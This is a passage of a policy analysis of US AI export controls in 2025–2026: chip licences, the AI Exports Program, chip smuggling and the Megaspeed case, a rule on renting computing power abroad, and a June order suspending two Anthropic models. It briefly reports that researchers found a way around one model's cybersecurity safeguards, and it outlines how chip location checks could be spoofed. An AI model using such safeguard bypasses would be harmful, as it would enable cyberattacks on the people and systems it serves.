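The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales of chip-making machines under a 2023 deal that rested on the claim that advanced computing in Chinese hands was a danger to everyone. By January 2026, BIS was willing to consider sales to China of a chip it had previously treated as too dangerous to export, provided that American customers were served first. It asked for no similar promise about customers in Germany or Japan, so their orders could in principle wait behind Chinese ones.

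American officials can argue that it makes sense to refuse China chip-making machines while selling it finished chips, because the machines help China build its own industry and the chips keep Chinese companies buying from abroad. This argument is awkward for allies. If the Dutch company ASML sells fewer machines to Chinese factories, those factories make fewer processors, and Chinese customers have more reason to buy from Nvidia. ASML loses revenue, while Nvidia gains a market and the US Treasury collects a duty.

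The Netherlands and Japan both kept their controls, so the sales did not break the 2023 deal. It is hard to tell how much the European complaint of double standards influenced any government, since the Dutch already had a strong commercial reason to resist the MATCH Act. The effect on AI safety rules would probably be similar, because an ally is less likely to accept a burdensome rule in the name of security after seeing Washington waive a security rule in return for payment.

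### The American AI Exports Program

Chip licences allow sales, and the American AI Exports Program tries to create them. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave Commerce 90 days to set up a scheme for exporting "full-stack" packages of American AI, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains. Commerce launched it in October and published the bidding rules in the Federal Register (2026) the following April. Companies must bid in groups, called consortia, and each package must cover five layers:

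1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for collecting, processing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

An American company must lead each consortium, and subsidiaries of foreign companies cannot do so. Foreign companies may join unless they are controlled by a "country of concern", a statutory category that includes China. In exceptional cases Commerce may let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply most of the hardware or the AI model, but only in a package for its home country. A French developer could therefore provide the model in a package for France but not for Kenya.

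The hardware should normally contain at least 51% US content by value, counting American manufacturing inputs, assembly and related services. This is a demanding target for AI hardware. A package with $60 million of processors made in Taiwan and $40 million of servers and cooling equipment made in Texas would have 40% US content unless part of the processors' value counted as American. Commerce may still accept a bidder that misses the target if officials decide that the package serves the national interest.

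Commerce judges models mainly by ownership. American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of the business that holds the intellectual property. An American company may also build a package around a foreign model with published weights, unless a developer from a country of concern made it. An American model can therefore qualify without any safety testing, and passing every available safety test would not make a Chinese open model eligible.

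Approved packages go onto what Commerce calls a "menu", which American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. The consortia can receive introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licence reviews and referrals for federal finance. As an example of such finance, the law firm Pillsbury cites ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026 to fund AI exports. Approval of a package does not guarantee an export licence or a loan.

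The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports 78 applications by the close of bidding at the end of June. On 16 November, Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the programme, now called the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the software company Salesforce combines its own cloud system with data tools, AI agents, and both its own and other developers' models.

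A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to offer only the layers the buyer wants. A group could presumably leave out the security layer if the buyer already had its own.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme should not simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The first approvals do not settle whether it is doing so. Salesforce already supported government work in more than 30 countries, and foreign ministries already know Microsoft well. A smaller company offering cybersecurity tools to an unfamiliar government might benefit much more from the programme.

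### Whether American systems carry American standards

Supporters say the programme will spread American standards as well as raise sales. Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt, quoted by the International Trade Administration, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". Few countries have the staff to test a frontier model themselves. If their ministries, banks and hospitals run American models on American clouds, they benefit from whatever testing and safeguards the developers have put in place. Developers in the United States can also correct a hosted model or block an abusive customer remotely. If the United States does not sell to these buyers, they may download a Chinese model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

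Commercial aircraft show that exports can spread standards in this way. Boeing needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can deliver a new type of airliner, and many foreign regulators have relied heavily on that approval. Airlines that bought Boeing planes were therefore getting planes built to American safety rules. This reliance can also spread mistakes, as when the FAA approved the 737 MAX with a flawed flight-control system and 346 people died in crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia before regulators grounded it.

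The AI programme lacks the binding domestic rule that made this work for aircraft. No federal law makes an American developer pass a safety test before it sells a model, so a foreign buyer gets only each company's own safety policy, which may be good but which the company can change. Some of these policies are still worth having, particularly for a country that would otherwise have no testing. An ally such as France or Germany, where the EU already regulates the largest models, would gain much less.

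Selling chips alone does even less to spread safety standards. A data centre with Nvidia processors can run a Chinese model as easily as an American one, and the published terms of the Gulf deals do not restrict which models buyers run. The full packages are more restrictive because they include the model and exclude Chinese ones.

The bidding rules require each consortium to describe how it will protect privacy and security. Commerce also considers whether the plans fit American cybersecurity standards or "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". The second option lets a package follow the buyer's existing standards instead of American ones, and the test is only one of several factors with no fixed weight. Commerce does not require consortia to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or withhold unsafe models, and the public terms of the Gulf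 chip deals contain no such duties either.

Supporters might reply that Washington can add conditions later, once buyers depend on American systems. There is some evidence for this in the UAE, where Commerce first approved chips for G42 in November 2025 and eight months later attached a deadline for the company to become American. But that demand concerned ownership rather than safety, and it may also have taught other buyers to expect surprises. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable US policy was both a risk and a "tremendous opportunity" for the Gulf, as businesses look for more stable places to put digital services.

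Commerce could add a safety condition to the export programme without a new law, because it chooses which packages to promote and can change the bidding rules by publishing a notice. It could ask each consortium to submit its main model to CAISI, the department's own testing centre, before Commerce promotes its package, and to share the results with buyers. The duty would fall on the American seller, so no ally would have to change its laws. A company that objected could still sell abroad without official backing, so bidders would accept the test only if priority reviews and introductions were worth the burden.

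## Chip diversion and the November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have had two main ways to use them. They can have the chips smuggled into China or rent chips in data centres abroad over the internet. Smuggling breaks US law, but until November 2026 exporters and their lawyers understood most renting to be legal.

### How many chips smugglers move

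Court cases give only a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) explains that the smugglers used front buyers, relabelled the chips with a fake brand and declared them as generic computer parts. One defendant allegedly helped stage sham inspections. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips in total.

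Estimates of the whole trade are larger and much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years. The range is wide partly because they relied heavily on press reports and other public evidence. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to identify at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. That method counts actual deals but misses any that left no records.

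Trade statistics don't show how many chips are diverted. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The gap could reflect large-scale smuggling, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. However, in February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers that they had declared for Malaysia and that may have gone elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025).

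### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, is the best-known case of renting, and US officials also suspect it of smuggling. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, which set up the Singapore business in 2023. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed then bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, by Bloomberg's count from trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, which would have cost about $3.5 billion, so renting may have given Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggling did.

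The evidence that Megaspeed sent chips into China is much weaker. In September 2024, a BIS official visited its Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. Officials worried that someone would ship the boxes on after the inspection, but they had no conclusive proof of this.

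Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the Commerce and Justice Departments' own timeline, published in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing and says that inspections found no illegal transfers.

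The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Newspapers reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the former head of Megaspeed, whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has found that she did, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that officials disagree about the evidence. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On the day he returned, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply them, which BIS will normally refuse. One of the seven is a unit of Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous".

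### What the November rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when published on 19 November, and BIS will consider public comments afterwards.

The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS deleted the country tiers, the licence-free small orders, the special status for approved data centres and the control on model weights. It kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is still under US jurisdiction after a Malaysian company builds it into a server.

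BIS replaced national quotas with a limit based on who uses the chips. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are China and the other places the Diffusion Rule barred. A company counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them, even if the company is registered in London.

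Each H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the 12,000,000 threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this at 95 standard servers, or only four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. The Diffusion Rule would have let most buyers import more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence.

That is a low limit by the standards of AI training. A developer running 758 H100s at their theoretical peak would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU regulates the largest models, and more than four years to perform 10²⁶, which is too slow for training a frontier model. BIS has set the threshold low enough to cover companies that only want to run models or adapt existing ones.

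BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work as one pool, so companies cannot escape the limit by spreading customers across buildings. A Chinese company renting 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Johor, Malaysia, would be over the threshold if the two sites were linked. The limit also covers indirect use, so if a Korean developer rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the supplier needs a licence even though its customer is Korean.

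It is less clear whether several small customers should be counted together or separately. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to the combined access of all covered companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group. A data centre with three unrelated Chinese customers using 300 chips each would be over the limit on the first reading and under it on the second.

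BIS made one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exception may help ByteDance and Alibaba, although Katten points out that one passage of the rule appears to contradict it by giving ranking and recommendation services only 90 days before they need a licence.

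### Five new countries and separate terms for the Emirates

BIS also began requiring a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it said had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials will decide case by case, considering how well each country runs its export controls and how closely it works with BIS. Commerce can add more countries and punish governments that "tolerate evasion", for instance by restricting imports from them or reducing their standing in the US export system.

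Buyers with an American parent don't need this licence if their suppliers report each transaction to BIS every month. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor there cannot. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to Microsoft.

The United Arab Emirates kept the better terms it won in July 2026. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that G42 no longer needs a licence and that BIS will presume approval for most Emirati buyers that still do.

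| Location of the data centre | Licence to receive advanced chips? | Limit on renting to Chinese companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany or Japan | No, unless the buyer's parent is in a restricted country | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Yes, decided case by case; American-owned buyers are exempt if suppliers report | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, with approval presumed; none for pre-approved companies | Yes |
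| United States | No, because nothing is exported | No |

The last row shows a surprising gap. A Chinese company can still rent a chip in Virginia without triggering the new control, because the chip has never left the country. American officials may prefer this arrangement, since they can subpoena a cloud company in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. It also sends business to American data centres.

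A third part of the rule makes it harder for factories abroad to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made at foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers from Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

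### What an allied operator has to do

Suppose a Dutch company has 6,000 H100s at two linked sites. It rents 1,000 to a Chinese games developer and the rest to European customers, and it wants to buy 2,000 more.

1. It identifies each customer's owners and ultimate parent, and looks for control from a restricted country as well as majority ownership.
2. It asks large customers whether they train models for, or supply models to, companies in restricted countries.
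3. It adds up the computing power that such companies receive across both sites. Here the games developer alone is over the limit.
4. It gives the results to its chip supplier, who must be able to show them to BIS. If the Dutch company refuses or cannot answer, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence.
5. To continue serving the games developer, it obtains a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Otherwise it can reduce the developer's share to 757 chips.
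6. It keeps checking, because a customer may change owners or purposes after the chips arrive.

Katten also recommends contracts that ban restricted uses and resale and let the operator audit customers and cut off service. Many Dutch operators will need to do little more, since they have no large Chinese customers. The hardest cases will involve brokers who resell computing time and cannot say who uses it. The rule also does not explain what happens if BIS has not decided on an application when the 90 days end.

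None of these steps concerns model safety. A Dutch customer could rent all 8,000 chips and train a model that helps people design viruses, and the operator would have no duty under this rule to test the model or ask whether anyone else had. But a Chinese company needs a licence to run a customer-service chatbot on 800 H100s. BIS justified the control by warning that adversaries could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, but it judges that danger by the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power.

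The rule requires operators to collect information that safety regulators would need. Operators that used to know only who paid the bill must now find out who owns their large customers and, in some cases, what those customers are training. Heim and O'Keefe wanted such checks as a condition of chip exports. A government that wanted notice of large training runs could build on the same records. But the checks are designed to find Chinese connections, so an operator may learn very little about a large European customer that has none.

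### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, so nothing is exported. The cloud industry built its compliance programmes on that opinion.

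BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let Commerce control cloud access to American technology. The House passed it in January by an overwhelming majority (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that physical controls did not cover remote access (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale's lawyers reason that if BIS thought it needed a new law, its authority under the existing one is doubtful.

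The government's best answer is that the rule regulates hardware. BIS already controls exports by end use, and it can forbid the use of chips in a data centre that serves Chinese companies just as it can forbid their use in a missile programme. The 2018 Act also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer has arguably changed the end use of its chips without moving them.

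This argument is strong for chips that a supplier has not yet shipped. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer since, because the use has not changed. BIS says such an operator must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition that licence would overcome. BIS could still refuse the operator new chips, and that threat may be enough to make it comply even if the legal theory fails.

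Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says that this phrase always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that BIS's guidance in May 2025 still treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. That guidance would have been strange if renting most of a data centre to these companies was already illegal.

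Courts may not soon settle whether BIS can regulate the use of chips already installed abroad or only their shipment. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. Few cloud companies will want to sue the office that licenses their chips. If BIS can regulate use, it could in principle require a safety test before a large training run on chips already abroad. Otherwise, it could impose that requirement only as a condition of the original export licence.

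### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Customer checks do little against smuggling, because smugglers lie about who the customer is. US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). Having each chip verify its own location is cheaper at scale.

The simplest design estimates a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A slow reply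 proves little, since the network may be congested. An owner who extracted the key could also have another machine answer in the chip's place.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it voluntarily, so supporters of location checks want to make them compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given Commerce 180 days to require location checks on exported advanced chips, and sellers would have had to report signs of diversion. The bill now before Congress would also accept inventory tracking. In mid-November, Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* described it as one of four chip security bills still awaiting a vote.

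Nvidia worries that buyers will see a tracking feature as a back door. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied the allegations. Allies might be more comfortable with inventory checks that their own officials carry out. Location checks also do nothing about renting, because a chip in Johor that serves Alibaba would correctly show up as being in Johor.

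### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their regulations, so the wording suggests that Commerce had resisted the measure.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained publicly on 13 November that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* relays an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back because listing the company might worsen trade tensions with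 China. Commerce denies that the confrontation Axios described between the two secretaries took place, and the White House said Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* cites a New York Times report about a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. This also raises a question about private interests, but the report does not establish that the relationship affected any decision.

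The administration's position on China remained inconsistent. Bessent said that Trump had made clear China should receive no Nvidia chip above the A100, but BIS had been willing since January to license the much faster H200. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that on the day the rule came out, Trump said that selling China "the other chips is a good thing". He was leaving for talks with President Xi Jinping, and one market analyst called the rule a "fresh bargaining chip". Foreign operators deciding whether to drop their Chinese customers had reason to wonder whether the rule would still be in place after the talks.

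### Early reactions

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Chinese AI companies had tried to reserve capacity abroad ahead of the rule. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised countermeasures, and that shares in two Malaysian data-centre contractors fell by nearly 20% in a day.

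Southeast Asian operators now face rivals with better terms. In *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that customers renting from American cloud providers would notice the curbs less than telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. He expected new projects to be delayed by months, partly because lenders won't commit until they know when the chips will arrive.

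Greg Poling of CSIS told Okun and Viterale that Washington was telling companies that want the best chips they "can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is less strict than that, with a threshold and case-by-case review, but a cautious operator may still turn away all Chinese customers. Beijing could then punish the operator for complying. In 2025, it warned that companies enforcing US restrictions on Huawei chips might be breaking Chinese law.

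The governments have been more accommodating than the companies. Singapore says that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and the two sides agreed to discuss "trusted access" for Singaporean users. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply. The government will instruct data centres not to serve the seven blacklisted companies, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will also make them disclose chip imports and power use. Both governments have a reason to go further, because BIS will weigh a country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews licences. BIS did not list a country's regulation of AI models among the factors it will consider.

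## The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to AI models

Export controls on chips limit who may own or rent computing power. In June 2026, five months before the rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department used the same law to restrict foreign access to two finished AI models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first time officials enforced export controls on access to a model. The restriction lasted 18 days and ended after the developer, Anthropic, strengthened a safeguard and made commitments about future releases.

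### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reported that organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos for this purpose.

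A week before the release, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary early access to models. Under it, developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive a model early. In the order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. He also gave security officials 60 days to develop classified tests to decide which models the arrangement should cover.

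Anthropic had already done much of what the order encourages. Before Fable 5 launched, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around those safeguards, and US officials feared that hostile users could use it for cyberattacks.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company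 90 minutes to comply.

The requirement covered foreign persons living in the United States, including students and some of Anthropic's engineers, as well as customers abroad. The company said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

### The two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and officials explained the order only later and piecemeal. David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5 and the company had refused. An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough.

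Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was asked at a congressional hearing in July about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce has not published that evaluation.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor and that other public models could do the same work without any bypass. It argued that if Commerce applied that standard to every developer, nearly all new releases would halt. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

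Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards that could underlie this disagreement. Under the first, a government can restrict a model only if it would let an adversary do something that existing tools do not already allow. Under the second, it can restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if existing tools offer the same ability. Anthropic relied on the first standard. The second is easier to apply, and there is a serious case for it, because officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may be too late to contain it. But it would cover almost every frontier model, and Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable abilities.

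This selectivity led some observers to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, and Lutnick could also have had a sound technical reason. Another explanation, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, comes from anonymous sources, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

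### How access came back

Lutnick sent two more letters. They changed the terms as follows.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Power that Commerce kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign person | Licence required for any foreign person | The requirement applies until further notice |
| 26 June | No change | No licence for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | To change the list at any time |
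| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required | To reimpose the requirement |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

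Foreign users waited longer for Mythos 5. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored the model to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. A water company in an allied country, for example, could legally use Mythos 5 but still could not get it.

In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

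- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm Spencer Fane, which pointed out these gaps, represented a customer that sued over the order, but its quotations from the letter match press reports of the terms.

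Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to notify officials of significant misuse and give government researchers computing power. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

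### A safety commitment from one company

The June order produced a clearer safety commitment than any other US export measure since 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required data centres to have guards and vetted staff, and the Gulf deals required buyers to control who used their chips. The June order affected how a developer tests, releases and monitors a model, and led to a change in a model already in use. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe had wanted Washington to ask foreign buyers to report AI incidents, and Commerce obtained a similar promise from an American seller.

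The pressure worked quickly because Anthropic lost far more than its foreign sales. It could not separate foreigners from Americans, so it lost all use of its two best models. Few buyers of American chips have faced such a sudden loss. Anthropic was also preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would not have liked a company whose main product the government could switch off.

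The order's added effect is harder to judge. Anthropic had been giving US officials models to test for nearly two years, and days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Some of the commitments therefore put existing practice into writing and added a penalty for stopping. The precise terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them. The new filter is the clearest change, but according to Anthropic it blocks something that weaker models could already do.

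Allied governments took on no obligations, since a licence requirement falls on the exporter, and Lutnick named no condition that a foreign government could meet to regain access to the models. Users in France, where the EU regulates the largest models, lost access on the same terms as users in countries with no AI law. When Fable 5 returned, foreign customers received the stronger filter along with everyone else. One company's safeguards can spread abroad this way without any ally adopting a rule, but other American or French developers can still use weaker ones.

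Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score the severity of safeguard failures. The score would be based on how much a failure adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easy it is to find. The company said its cooperation with the government could be the start of a template for "effective global coordination". A shared score would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government mainly disagreed about severity. Taking part is voluntary, however, and the score would not settle how a government should respond to a high result.

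### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

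The second provision fits the reported danger, since a foreign intelligence service could plausibly want a model that is good at finding software flaws. But it does not fit the breadth of Lutnick's order, which covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could answer that an online service cannot reliably tell a Canadian accountant from a Russian agent posing as one.

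The first provision, section 4817, calls for interagency review and public comment before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which expressly provides for such letters, but weaker for section 4817, which has its own procedure.

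### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses Fable 5. Rozenshtein identifies three things Commerce might count as the export: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The strongest case is for controlling the weights. If Anthropic gives an engineer from India a copy of the weights in San Francisco, that is probably a deemed export to India, even though nothing has left the country. Subscribers never receive the weights, so this theory covers only a few employees. Applying it would also keep some of the researchers who could fix a faulty safeguard away from the model.

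A model's answers are a narrower target for controls. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to tidy up a payroll program, the reply contains nothing that the EAR control. If the model gave working instructions for a controlled cyberattack tool, the reply might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. On this theory, Commerce could restrict the second reply but would struggle to justify banning the first. Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers.

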